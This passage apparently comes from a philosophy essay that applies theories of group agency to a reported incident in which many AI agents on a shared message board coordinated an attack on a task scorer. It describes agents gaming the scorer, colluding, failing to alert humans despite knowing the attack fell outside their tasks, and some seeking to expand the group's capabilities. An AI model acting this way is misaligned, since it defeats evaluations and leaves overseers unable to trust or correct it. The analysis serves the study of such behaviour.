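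Interpretivism adds to such tests the question of what the group as a whole would do if circumstances changed. Suppose someone had convinced every agent on the board that the scorer made no check. If the agents only wanted to pass their own tasks, we would expect nearly all of them to submit their answers and the projects to end within hours. If the board had acquired an aim of its own, such as gaining access to more systems, we would expect some agents to keep working on it after their own tasks no longer required it. METR reports that some agents did want to increase what the collective could do in general, but nobody has run this experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion requires interventions of this kind.

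The account also supplies a standard of unity that an investigator could apply to the agents' messages. She could count how many holds the agents respected, how long they kept relying on a claim after someone refuted it, and how often they finished an assignment after the agent that gave it had gone. She would have plenty of data, since METR found about 3,800 coordination messages and almost 25,000 messages addressed to particular agents. A few teams might score high on these measures even if the board as a whole scored low.

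Anyone reading the transcripts one at a time could have seen that something had gone wrong, without a theory of group agency. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and METR's scan found at most six that considered alerting a human, none of which did. The theory is more useful for deciding how to respond. If the agents merely shared a goal, stopping the coordinators would leave the rest with the same reasons to cheat. If the board was a group agent, other agents might take over the coordinators' assignments, so one would have to shut down the board as well.

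### Members with little else to do

Rovane's claim that a group's members may become smaller agents is easier to accept for OpenAI's agents than for the professors in her department, because the agents had so little to do outside the board. Each had one task and a budget, and stopped running when it finished or the budget ran out. If such an agent gives all its remaining effort to a group, there may be no smaller point of view left, and it could be easier to count many runs as one agent under Rovane's theory.

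But the agents did have their own tasks, and some were reluctant to give them up. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that sacrificing its run would help the team but "forfeits our chance". By "our" it meant its own, not the team's. Individual agents often called themselves "we", so an interpreter shouldn't take the word as a sign of a shared standpoint. Other agents urged this one to go ahead, and it agreed after concluding that its own chance was probably close to zero. It seems to have had a separate point of view that contained little besides one goal, and few reasons to hold back once that goal looked hopeless.

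Dissent can also come from sources other than a private life. The agent that refused to join the attack said it did so because the activity was malicious. Neither its task nor the board had given it that reason, so the reason presumably came from its training, but the agents that joined were mostly copies of the same model.
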